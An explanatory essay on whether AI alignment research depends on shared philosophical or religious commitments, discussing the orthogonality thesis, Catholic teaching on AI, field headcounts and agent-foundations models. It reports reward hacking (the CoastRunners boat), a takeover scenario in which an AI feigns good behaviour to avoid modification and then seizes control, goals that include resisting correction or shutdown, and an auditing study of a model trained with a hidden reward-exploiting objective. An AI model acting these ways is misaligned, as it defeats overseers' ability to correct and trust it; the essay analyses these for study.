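# Whether AI alignment research requires a shared worldview, and how philosophical commitments affect who joins the field

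## What is meant by a shared worldview, and who works on alignment?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good. Much of it grew out of a few small communities whose members were mostly atheists and mostly thought of minds as a kind of computation. The field has since spread to companies, universities and governments, and people disagree about whether newcomers need to share the founders' outlook. This disagreement is hard to make progress on because people use both "need" and "outlook" to mean several different things.

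### What alignment researchers worry about

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. They wanted the boat to finish quickly, but they trained the program to maximize points, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without ever finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average. The program worked as trained, but its training rewarded a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

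A boat going in circles hurts nobody, and the researchers could see the failure on the screen, but alignment researchers worry about systems that are harder to check and can do more damage. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes the problem as keeping a system's actions consistent with human goals, values and intentions as its abilities grow. That definition involves a choice, because intentions and values can conflict. A system that faithfully helps a fraudster is following its user's intentions but violating other people's values, so anyone who wants alignment to mean more than obedience has to say something about what is good.

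The most serious version of the worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with experts from March 2023 to February 2024, describes the usual scenario, in which someone builds a system that is very good at getting things done but whose goals differ somewhat from its operator's. The system may behave well for a time so that nobody modifies it. It then takes control of the world, because control would help with almost any goal. Seven of the interviewees accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it outright. Most of them understood "existential catastrophe" as the philosopher Toby Ord does, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with everyone still alive.

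The story depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is false and very intelligent systems develop good goals simply because they are intelligent, there is much less to worry about.

"AI safety" is a looser and wider term than alignment. It also covers criminals' use of AI, the security of AI systems and, often, work on law and policy. Most estimates of the field's size are for AI safety rather than alignment alone.

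### The layers of a worldview

A worldview is a person's commitments about what exists, what minds are, what is valuable and how to form beliefs. Politics is a fifth part worth treating separately, because people often infer someone's politics from the other four and are often wrong.

Naturalism is the position on what exists that matters most for alignment's history. Naturalists believe that only the natural world studied by science exists, with no gods, souls or other supernatural things. Theists, who believe in a God, reject this view.

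There are several views of what minds are. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or fully determined by the physical, so an exact physical copy of a person would have all the same thoughts and pains. Computationalism is the view that to have a mind is to carry out the right computations, which silicon could do as well as brain tissue. Dualism is the view that the mind is not wholly physical. Substance dualists think the mind is a separate thing, such as a soul. Property dualists think there is only the physical brain, but that it has extra properties, such as the way a toothache feels, that a complete physical description would leave out.

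The layer of value covers whether only outcomes matter or some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, and whether animals, people not yet born and perhaps machines count morally. It includes longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The layer of how to form beliefs covers what a person treats as a good reason. Some people put a probability on nearly everything and will follow an argument to a very strange conclusion. Others give more weight to tradition, scripture or expert consensus, or distrust any long argument that nobody can test. Politics covers questions such as how far the state should regulate companies.

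People tend to acquire these commitments together, from their families, universities and friends, so one can easily seem to imply another. Ruth and Tom are two hypothetical alignment researchers.

| Layer | Ruth | Tom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What exists | God, who made the world and sustains it | Only the natural world |
| What minds are | Computations, which God chose to make out of matter | Biological processes, which no computer has |
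| What is valuable | Duties that no good outcome can override | The total wellbeing of everyone, now and in the far future |
| How to form beliefs | Explicit probabilities on most questions | Experiments and track records; little trust in numbers for one-off events |
| Politics | Wary of regulation | Wants the state to license powerful AI |

Ruth, a theist, thinks a machine could have a mind, and Tom, an atheist, thinks it couldn't, though this is the question people most often assume atheism settles. Both views are consistent. Ruth's belief in God does not commit her to the view that thinking requires a soul. She supposes that a creator who could make thinking things out of carbon could also let people make them out of silicon. Tom is a physicalist, but he rejects computationalism because he thinks the material matters. He says a computer model of a brain has no thoughts, just as a computer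 model of a storm gets nobody wet. The comparison comes from the philosopher John Searle, who held roughly this view of minds.

Real philosophers hold similarly mixed views. David Chalmers defends a property dualism that he calls naturalistic. It includes no gods or souls, only further laws of nature that connect physical processes with experience. So "atheist", "naturalist", "physicalist" and "computationalist" are not interchangeable. Anyone who claims that alignment researchers share a worldview has to specify which layer they share, and evidence about one layer, such as a survey of religious belief, is at best weak evidence about another.

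### Intelligence and consciousness

Ruth and Tom could look at the circling boat together and agree about what to fix. Their disagreement about minds would not come up, because it is mostly about consciousness, and the problem with the boat is what the program did.

A theory of intelligence is about how well a system can do things like plan, write code, persuade people or win at chess, while a theory of consciousness is about whether it feels anything as it does them. People who agree that chess programs beat every living human player can still disagree about whether those programs experience anything. The two kinds of theory are easy to confuse because words like "think" and "understand" cover both subjects. When Tom denies that a computer thinks, he may be predicting that it will fail at some task, which experiments can test, or he may mean that it will succeed without experiencing anything.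 Someone who means only the second can reject computationalism and still expect computers to outdo people at everything.

Dualists divide in the same way. Some believe that reasoning requires a soul, so they have to expect a limit to what machines can do, and each new machine ability counts somewhat against their belief. Others believe that only feeling requires a soul and need not expect any limit. Knowing that a researcher is a dualist is therefore little help in predicting how capable they think AI will become.

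### Four senses of "needed"

People who say alignment research requires a certain worldview might mean that nobody can state the problem without it. The argument for taking AI risk seriously would then depend on a premise about God, souls or the nature of mind, and anyone who rejected that premise would have no reason to accept the conclusion. Writing out the argument would show whether it has such a premise. Surveys of people's beliefs can't show this, because everyone who accepts an argument could be an atheist even if the argument doesn't assume atheism.

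The claim that alignment research requires a shared worldview might instead mean that a person needs the worldview to do competent work. But researchers can use a claim as a working assumption without believing it. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes without believing they exist. Similarly, an alignment researcher can model an AI system as maximising a score while doubting that real systems behave so simply. Finding an assumption in published papers therefore doesn't show that competent work requires believing it. One would have to show that people who only borrow the assumption do worse research than people who believe it, for instance because they miss problems that a believer would notice.

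A shared worldview may also affect who is trusted and hired. Funders and research leads have to judge strangers quickly, and they may treat a shared worldview as a sign of good judgement. A researcher who doesn't share theirs could then understand the problem, do excellent work on it and still not get the grant. Whether this happens is a question about institutions, so the evidence has to come from hiring practices and from the people who joined, left or never got in.

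Or the worldview might just be common among people in the field without being required. Most geologists in Norway speak Norwegian, for example, but geology doesn't require it. Where a group differs from the public, the cause may be a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from who joins or leaves rather than from how membership changes people. A field that recruits mainly from computer science departments and a few internet forums will end up with the beliefs common in those places, even if nobody in the field asks about them.

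People arguing about alignment's culture often confuse these senses and draw conclusions that don't follow. A critic may infer that the field's ideas are secular because nearly everyone in it is. A defender may infer that religious people face no obstacle because the argument for alignment work has no premise about God. Later sections discuss each sense separately, beginning with the statement of the problem.

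### Who does the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped to found the field's oldest organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He set out to build advanced AI, but within a few years he came to think that building it carelessly would be a disaster. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where academics studied such risks until it closed in 2024.

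Yudkowsky also recruited people indirectly. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote about 700 blog posts on how to reason well, known as the Sequences, and in 2009 he founded the forum LessWrong for people who had liked them. Its readers and writers are known as the rationalist community. In their guide for new users, LessWrong's moderators define a more rational way of reasoning as one that more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions. They add that one of Yudkowsky's "ulterior motives" was to help people think about AI, at a time when few took its dangers seriously. They also send newcomers to the Sequences to learn the site's "culture and shared assumptions", so the idea that participants should have a common background comes from within the community.

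Alignment research drew money and staff early on from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA's largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

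By then the work was moving into companies. Google DeepMind and OpenAI set up safety teams, and in 2021 a group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which presented itself as the more careful developer. University groups multiplied, and in 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Singh, drawing on The Economist, reports that 29 newer private laboratories were founded over two years with a combined 23 billion dollars, though only some make safety a central aim. The companies now hire well beyond computer science. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) names two philosophers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin, who gave up university posts for Google DeepMind, and three economists who made similar moves.

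MIRI, the founders' institute, has turned from technical research to advocacy. Many of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* criticised it, and some said the field as a whole had been too insular. No MIRI staff were available for interview. MIRI is therefore a poor guide to what people in the field now think.

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated the number at about 400, up from an earlier figure of 300. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 1,100 full-time workers, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. The technical side had grown by roughly 21 percent a year. These figures are rough, since they come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, with an intuitive guess at the end. They also leave out people who work on safety only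 part of the time. One commenter noted that each new edition had revised its estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50 percent higher, or even double.

Safety researchers at the companies are the hardest to count. The same analysis attributes 40 technical safety researchers to Anthropic, 30 to Google DeepMind and 15 to OpenAI. For the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked the London firm Glass.ai to search public profiles for safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI. Glass.ai found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, including 119 at Anthropic. It used a broad definition that included security workers, temporary fellows and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. Even so, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all said the figure was too low, though none provided another.

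I would not lean on any of these totals, but the growth they show is too large to be an artefact of the counting.

A commenter on the 2025 analysis who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI at the time. If that memory is roughly right, nearly everyone now in the field arrived after its founding culture had formed, and many came through a company or a university department rather than LessWrong. A survey of people from the forums and the organisations that grew up around them will probably show more agreement than a survey of everyone whose job is to make AI systems safe.

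## Does the case for AI risk depend on a theory of mind or on atheism?

People state the case for AI risk in many versions, but most of them include something like these five premises:

1. Machines can come to outperform people at most tasks, including planning, persuasion and scientific research.
2. Such machines can act as if they were pursuing goals.
3. Being very capable does not guarantee having good goals. (This is a weak form of the orthogonality thesis.)
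4. Most goals give whoever pursues them reasons to gain resources and to resist anyone who tries to correct them or switch them off.
5. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend.

If all five premises are true and companies build such machines anyway, some of the machines could well end up with bad goals and with both the ability and the incentive to take control from people. People who accept every premise still disagree widely about how likely this is.

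None of the premises mentions God, souls or consciousness, but a premise can depend on something it doesn't mention. It is therefore worth asking whether five people who seem likely to object could accept them. The first three are a substance dualist, a property dualist and John Searle, who thought that computation is not enough for understanding. The other two are a Thomist, a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and a moral realist who thinks that reason leads to goodness. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them.

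### Can a machine without a mind outperform people?

Substance dualists have the best reason to reject the first premise. René Descartes, the most famous of them, accepted in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that someone might build a machine that utters words. But he thought no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also thought machines might beat people at some tasks but would always fail at others, because they would lack reason, which he attributed to the soul.

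The first half of Descartes's prediction has turned out wrong, since chatbots now give sensible answers to most of what people type. A modern dualist can reply that conversation never needed a soul but some other ability does, such as real scientific insight. That position is consistent, and anyone who holds it about enough abilities can reject premise 1, so the case for AI risk fails on at least one theory of mind. But relying on that theory means predicting what machines will be unable to do, and such predictions have fared badly so far.

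The mathematician Alan Turing answered a religious version of the same objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). According to this "theological objection", thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God gave to people but not to animals or machines, so no machine can think. Turing replied that this limits God's power. God could surely give a soul to an elephant, presumably one whose brain was good enough to use it, and he could do the same for a machine. The engineers who built the machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children.

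Turing admitted that theological arguments didn't much impress him, so he was arguing from premises he didn't believe. His reply does show that belief in souls is compatible with thinking machines. But it gives no reason to expect that God would put a soul in a computer, and many believers will doubt it. This hardly matters for AI risk, because premise 1 is about what machines do, and a machine might do all of it without a soul.

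The property dualist has less to object to. David Chalmers's paper *The Singularity* (2010) is among the more careful arguments that machines will far exceed human intelligence. His dualism is only about experience. He thinks the physical processes in a brain are enough to account for behaviour, so a machine with no experiences could still plan and persuade. One of his arguments does include a premise about the mind. He reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to copy its workings on a computer, and that the copy would be an AI. A substance dualist who thinks the soul moves the brain can deny the first step, but that blocks only one route to AI, and companies built today's chatbots without copying a brain.

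Searle's objection is about understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he distinguished weak AI, the claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. (Many people now use "strong AI" instead to mean AI that is as capable as a person.) Searle accepted weak AI and attacked strong AI with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position.

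Philosophers still argue about whether Searle was right, but his Chinese room argument assumes from the start that the room gives excellent answers. If the questions were about how to break into a bank's computers, the answers would be just as dangerous to the bank whether or not the man in the room understood them.

Thomists have their own reasons for denying that machines think. Aquinas held that the intellect grasps universal natures, such as what it is to be a triangle, and that no bodily organ could do this. James Ross's *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) gives a modern version of the argument. It argues that a physical process never determines exactly which mathematical function it carries out, because any finite run of outputs fits many functions, whereas a person who adds is definitely adding. On this view an adding machine only simulates addition, but it still gets the totals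 right. A Thomist can therefore deny that machines think and still accept premise 1. A Thomist who also expects a limit on what machines can do is making a further prediction, as Descartes did.

### Goals without desires

Searle rejected the conclusion that AI might destroy humanity because he rejected the second premise. In *What Your Computer Can't Know* (2014), a review of a book by Nick Bostrom, he argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives. He granted that people could program robots to kill, but he thought a computer could not set out to destroy anyone on its own, because that would take a real motive, and real motives require consciousness.

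This argument would be a good reply to someone who expected machines to hate people, but it doesn't refute premise 2, which is only that machines can act *as if* they were pursuing goals. The program that played CoastRunners had no desire for points in Searle's sense, yet it still circled the lagoon and rammed the other boats. Saying it had a goal is shorthand for saying that training had shaped it to do whatever raised the score.

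Aquinas would have readily accepted premise 2. One of his arguments for God's existence begins from the observation that things without knowledge act for an end, as an arrow does when an archer shoots it at a target. He added that the arrow gets its end from the archer. A Thomist may suppose that a machine likewise gets its goals from its maker, which makes premise 5 harder to accept.

The fourth premise is about means and ends. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any final goal will do better at it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, gets smarter and has more resources. This reasoning would apply to any agent that can plan, whatever kind of thing it is. People dispute premise 4, often because they doubt that trained systems pursue anything consistently enough for the reasoning to apply. A Catholic or an atheist could take either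 side of that dispute. The same is true of premise 5, which describes the state of a technology.

### Would a very intelligent machine also be good?

A moral realist can raise a serious objection to the third premise. The argument is that there are moral truths, that a good enough reasoner will discover them, and that anyone who really understands that an act is wrong will be moved not to do it. If so, a machine that reasons far better than people should also behave better than people.

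People can believe this without being religious. Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself is the source of moral duties. In the survey of academic philosophers that David Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2020, about 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and only about 19 percent accepted or leaned towards theism, so most of the realists were not theists. Many realists, however, doubt that moral knowledge always motivates whoever has it.

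For the objection to succeed, the machine's moral motive must also outweigh its other goals, and the moral truth must favour keeping people alive. If the moral truth were that total happiness should be as large as possible, a machine that discovered it might replace people with beings that are happier and need fewer resources.

Philosophers call the opposing view Humean, after David Hume, who held that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't by itself make them want anything. If Hume was right, premise 3 follows easily. Bostrom concluded in the 2012 paper that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a machine could have other desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs, or it could be very intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be built so differently from a person that it has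 nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, in which case a theory of how human beliefs motivate wouldn't apply to it.

Bostrom also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether Parfit was right, because even an irrational man could be brilliant at arranging his life so that all his pain falls on Tuesdays.

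The narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis easier to defend, but the thesis may then no longer apply to the machines that the case for AI risk is about. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022) that this case relies on two different notions of intelligence. A machine would need intelligence in the broad, human sense to take over the world, but its goals can be arbitrary only if it has intelligence in the narrow sense, because a broadly intelligent machine could also ask whether its goals were worth having.

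This is a good objection to anyone who defines intelligence one way in premise 1 and another way in premise 3. But a machine can question a goal without giving it up. It needs some standard to judge whether the goal is worth having, and if that standard comes from its present goals, they will usually pass. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a human example in *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024). Someone can be convinced by an argument that they ought to give their money away and still not do it. He thinks most moral realists would accept that machines could be like this too, and that few would skip training a machine to behave well and trust it to reason its way there. Their view is then hard to tell apart from Eliezer Yudkowsky's, since he also expects a very capable machine to know exactly what people mean by "good".

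Stafiniak (2026), in *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, defends a more ambitious realism. He self-published the essay and wrote it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and its theory of what exists is very speculative. He distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which for him includes the capacity to evaluate one's own objectives and to see oneself as one agent among others. He argues that moral truths are truths about what it is to have a perspective on the world, so any mind that can reflect on its own perspective can discover them. Yet he grants that a powerful system without this capacity could be indifferent to value, which is all premise 3 requires.

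Christian theology has an example of an intelligence that knows the good and rejects it, as Carlsmith notes. Aquinas held that angels have far better intellects than people do, and that some of them fell. He thought that nobody can want evil simply because it is evil, so he would have rejected the full orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal is possible. But premise 3 is only that great ability and bad aims can go together, which anyone who believes in the devil already accepts.

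So only a fairly small group of people can deny premise 3, those who think that understanding the good guarantees acting on it, in machines as well as in people. Socrates held something like this view about people, and it remains a respectable position. But even someone who extends it to machines should want to know when a machine will gain that understanding, because it might be able to do a great deal of damage first.

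### The Vatican on artificial intelligence

The Catholic Church is a good test case because it rejects almost everything a critic might think the case for AI risk assumes. In January 2025, Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence.

The Vatican writes there that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think". Its reasoning is closer to Aquinas than to Descartes, because it treats soul and body as a single nature and understanding as belonging to the whole living person. Since an AI system has no body, no childhood and no openness to truth and goodness, the Vatican concludes that it can't understand anything, feel empathy or bear moral responsibility. The Vatican also has doubts about the word "intelligence" and prefers to call AI a product of human intelligence.

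Very little of this concerns performance. In the same note, the Vatican accepts that AI often matches or surpasses people in speed and skill at producing text and images, and that it can supersede them in fields such as data analysis and medical diagnosis. Some of the limits the Vatican names may be temporary, since it says AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. Others, such as the inability to feel empathy, are about experience. Neither kind of limit would make a powerful machine safe, and a machine without moral discernment is roughly what alignment researchers fear.

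The note comes closest to the alignment problem in a paragraph about goals. The Vatican claims that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", much as Aquinas's arrow flies toward the target the archer chose. In the next sentence, it warns that people may lose the ability to keep AI serving human purposes as systems learn more independently, and it then asks how to ensure that AI works for people and not against them.

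These sentences are consistent only if assigning a goal is different from getting what one meant. OpenAI's researchers assigned the CoastRunners program its goal in the sense that they chose the score it trained on. Someone who takes "assigned" to mean "intended" will conclude that dangerous machines can come only from wicked or careless owners, and will miss premise 5. A Catholic reader could easily make that mistake, but it doesn't depend on beliefs about souls, because anyone who thinks of a computer as something that follows instructions could make it too.

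The Vatican also mentions existential risk in the note's section on warfare. It reasons that autonomous weapons that kill precisely are a small step from machines capable of mass destruction. It reports that some AI researchers fear such technology could threaten whole regions or humanity itself, and adds that "this danger demands serious attention". In the next paragraph, however, it calls misuse by malicious people the "more immediate and pressing concern". Elsewhere, the note discusses machines more intelligent than people, partly as a hope among futurists and partly as a possible idol. The Vatican thus took the risk of extinction seriously in 2025, but tied it more to weapons than to a capable system with the wrong goal.

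Francis's successor, Leo XIV, returned to the subject in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative types of papal document. The Vatican press office notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), dates its signing to 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. Nicole Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’* that Leo XIV called for robust regulation and a slowdown.

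Pope Leo XIV did not discuss the risk of extinction from a misaligned superintelligence, and people who worry about that risk criticized the omission. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom considered it a worse flaw than the pope's superficial treatment of work. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* makes a similar complaint and adds that the Vatican had done better in the 2025 note. Haggstrom remarks that the same omission is common in writing on AI ethics, much of which is entirely secular, so theology may not explain it.

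By autumn the pope was more direct. Mares's *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (2026) reports that a journalist asked him on a flight home from France on 28 September 2026 whether AI might wipe out humanity. He answered that people should take the experts' concerns seriously and that he didn't think they were "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) describes this as an apparent rebuke of President Trump.

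Remarks to reporters carry much less weight than an encyclical. Still, within about twenty months, the Church's leaders discussed extinction under the heading of war, left it out of their main document on AI, and then defended the people who warn about it. Their doctrine of the soul was the same throughout, so it can't have determined how much attention they gave the danger.

### Providence and the afterlife

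A person can accept all five premises and still not worry much. Many religious people believe in providence, the doctrine that God governs history, and some may think God would not let machines end it. Chalmers qualifies the premises of his argument about superhuman AI with "absent defeaters", meaning that they hold unless something such as a war or deliberate prevention gets in the way. Divine intervention would also be a defeater, though it would stop the catastrophe and not necessarily the technology.

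The comfort this gives depends on what a believer thinks God has guaranteed. Few believers think that he prevents every disaster, since he did not prevent the Black Death or the Holocaust. To be reassured, they would need to believe more specifically that he will not permit extinction. Some Christians base this belief on God's promise to Noah after the flood, or on the expectation that there will be people on Earth when Christ returns. Even so, God might allow a catastrophe that killed most people and left the rest under the control of machines for centuries.

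Belief in an afterlife can make human extinction seem either less bad or worse. If the dead go on to eternal life, extinction would not end everything valuable. But the same reasoning would make every death matter less, and religions that teach an afterlife still forbid murder and run hospitals. And if eternal life is open to everyone who is born, extinction would deprive an enormous number of possible people of it.

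Views about minds can also change how bad it would seem for machines to replace humanity. People who reject computationalism have, if anything, more reason to fear this. A computationalist might take some consolation in the thought that the machines could have rich lives of their own. But if Searle is right that running a program never produces consciousness, a world containing only computers might contain no experience at all.

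Religious traditions also give people reasons to act. In *Antiqua et Nova* the Vatican teaches that God has called human beings to cultivate and care for the world, a role Christians often call stewardship. It says that only people, not machines, can be morally responsible, and it quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev's view that shifting responsibility onto a machine is unworthy of a human being. A believer who accepts this can't leave the risks of AI for God to deal with.

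Carlsmith, who does not believe in God, similarly notes that theists usually deny that God's goodness excuses passivity. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, for instance, saw people both as creatures who should be humble and as creators who must take responsibility and stand against evil. Leo seems to combine the two attitudes. He told the reporters on the plane that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. In the same answer, Winfield reports, he said that closing one's eyes to the danger was probably not the most responsible course.

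### Deep atheism

Carlsmith's essays also contain the most interesting case that atheism does matter to the argument. He calls the denial of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God "shallow atheism". "Deep atheism" is a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, and his main example is Yudkowsky. In the next essay, *When "Yang" Goes Wrong*, Carlsmith describes himself as a shallow atheist and a sceptic about moral realism, so he has some sympathy with deep atheism.

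He reconstructs the reasoning behind it roughly as follows. If a perfect God made the world, then everything that exists is good underneath, even when nobody can see how. Without God, nothing guarantees this, and most things won't be good, because being good means being one particular way out of a great many. Shaking a box of sand is similarly unlikely to produce a sandcastle. Most things will be neither good nor bad.

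Yudkowsky then extends the same mistrust to intelligence. Intelligence helps an agent achieve its goals, but it doesn't determine what those goals are. People's goals come from the values that evolution happened to give them, and a machine won't share those values unless somebody manages to build them in.

Carlsmith admits that the argument about the sand is far from rigorous. It depends on what one values, since someone who thinks the only good is the absence of suffering should be satisfied with most boxes of sand. It is also only a starting point, which evidence can quickly override. This second weakness is important for AI because companies train their systems on human writing and select for behaviour that people like, so the results aren't much like random arrangements of sand. Whether the training reliably produces good goals is still in dispute, but that question belongs to premise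 5, and answering it requires experiments.

Yudkowsky also makes a claim stronger than any of the five premises. He thinks value is "fragile", so that a future not shaped in detail by human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. If he is right, alignment has to be extremely precise. Stafiniak replies with a dilemma. If human values would converge after enough reflection, then Aztec priests and modern Scandinavians would end up with the same values, so the target must be very large. If they would not converge, there is no single target to miss.

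Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. Aztecs and Scandinavians share human brains and human childhoods, so if their values converged, that would show little about what values a machine would end up with. And even if humans have many different sets of values, a machine's values could match none of them. Stafiniak himself expects a different danger, that a powerful system will make some monstrous set of values permanent.

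The mistrust of intelligence in deep atheism is premise 3 in stronger language. Believers in fallen angels can accept it too, so it isn't especially atheist. The mistrust of nature is closer to a temperament, and it mostly affects where people place the burden of proof. For example, two researchers might agree that nobody has shown a certain AI system to be safe, but one might treat this as an emergency and the other as normal for a new technology.

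Carlsmith thinks careful people can differ here, because how far to trust one's parents, institutions or civilisation depends largely on evidence. He also credits Kaj Sotala with the point that constant vigilance uses up resources, so the mere possibility of danger doesn't justify it.

Religious people can have the wary temperament too. A Christian who believes that sin has damaged everything people do has good reason to distrust a powerful new invention. Many atheists lack this temperament. Some of them trust markets or scientific progress to sort things out, and a deep atheist would reject that trust along with belief in God. Carlsmith's evidence comes mainly from Yudkowsky's essays and fiction. It helps explain why the danger seemed obvious to one very influential person, but it is much weaker evidence about why anyone else came to believe in the danger.

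## Which alignment research builds in assumptions about mind or value?

Areas of alignment research differ in what they assume about mind and value. Most alignment researchers study existing AI systems, which they can do without any view about souls or consciousness. Assumptions about the mind matter in some of the more theoretical areas, and assumptions about what is good matter wherever somebody has to decide what a system should be aligned to.

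### Work on existing systems

Interpretability researchers try to work out how the numbers inside a neural network produce its outputs. Evaluators test what a system can do and what it tends to do. Other researchers develop training methods that make good behaviour more likely.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) combined these kinds of work. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a bad objective to test whether other researchers could find it. Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second program that scores the chatbot's answers. Marks's team trained their model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Four teams who didn't know the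 objective then investigated. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data worked out what was wrong with it, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not.

The researchers used "objective" to mean a pattern in behaviour, in which the model's answers shifted towards whatever a reward model would score highly. A team can test this kind of claim by predicting how the model will answer new questions. Ruth, the theist who thinks machines could have minds, and Tom, the atheist who thinks they couldn't, could have worked on the same team without their disagreement coming up. Dung writes more generally, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, that people have to be able to interpret a system as goal-directed before they can ask whether it is aligned, but that the system may lack goals "in a substantive sense".

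### AIXI and the agent outside the world

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would be like. Its best-known model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing the percepts and gives shorter programs more weight. The probability it assigns to a series of percepts, given its own actions, is roughly

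P(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p that outputs those percepts when it receives those actions as input. A program of 10 bits contributes about a thousandth and one of 20 bits about a millionth. AIXI then picks the action that leads to the most expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI, because the sum is impossible to compute exactly, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal intelligence.

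The actions stand to the right of the double bar because they come from outside the programs in the sum. Those programs predict percepts and do not have to explain how the agent chooses its actions. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that something in the environment might change how it chooses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compares it to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing that happens in the game can damage the player's brain.

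In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) explains why this is a problem for anyone who wants to build a real machine on this model. He imagines two simple computers, Alice (the agent) and Everett (the rest of the world), that can only exchange ones and zeros. Suppose Alice starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, copies whatever Alice sends, or sends the opposite. Alice sends a 1 and gets a 1 back. That rules out "always 0" and "the opposite", leaving the other two with a probability of one half each. With enough hypotheses, Alice can learn to predict any Everett that follows a computable rule.

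But every hypothesis Alice can consider is about which digit will arrive next. A real machine's environment can also melt it or rewrite its memory without sending any signal. If Alice were a robot near a volcano, it could not consider the hypothesis that the lava destroys it and no more digits arrive. Programmers could teach it by hand to avoid lava, but they would have to foresee every such danger.

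Bensinger's alternative is a machine that models itself as a physical thing in the world. His example, Cai, has hypotheses about which part of its body sees and which part acts, so it can infer that an anvil landing on the seeing part would end its observations. If its goal is to turn tiles grey, it can also infer that breaking would mean fewer grey tiles. Bensinger calls the general problem naturalized induction. In the preceding post of his series, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, he describes the problem as the leading models' failure to let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

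Bensinger says he wants a "physicalist" AI, but this mostly doesn't require the field to take sides on the nature of mind. A person can believe in human souls and still expect an anvil dropped on a computer to stop it. A Thomist, who thinks a computer is purely physical, has particularly good reason to want it to model itself as physical. As one commenter on Bensinger's post noted, even people who say they believe in souls act on the knowledge that drugs and head injuries change how people think.

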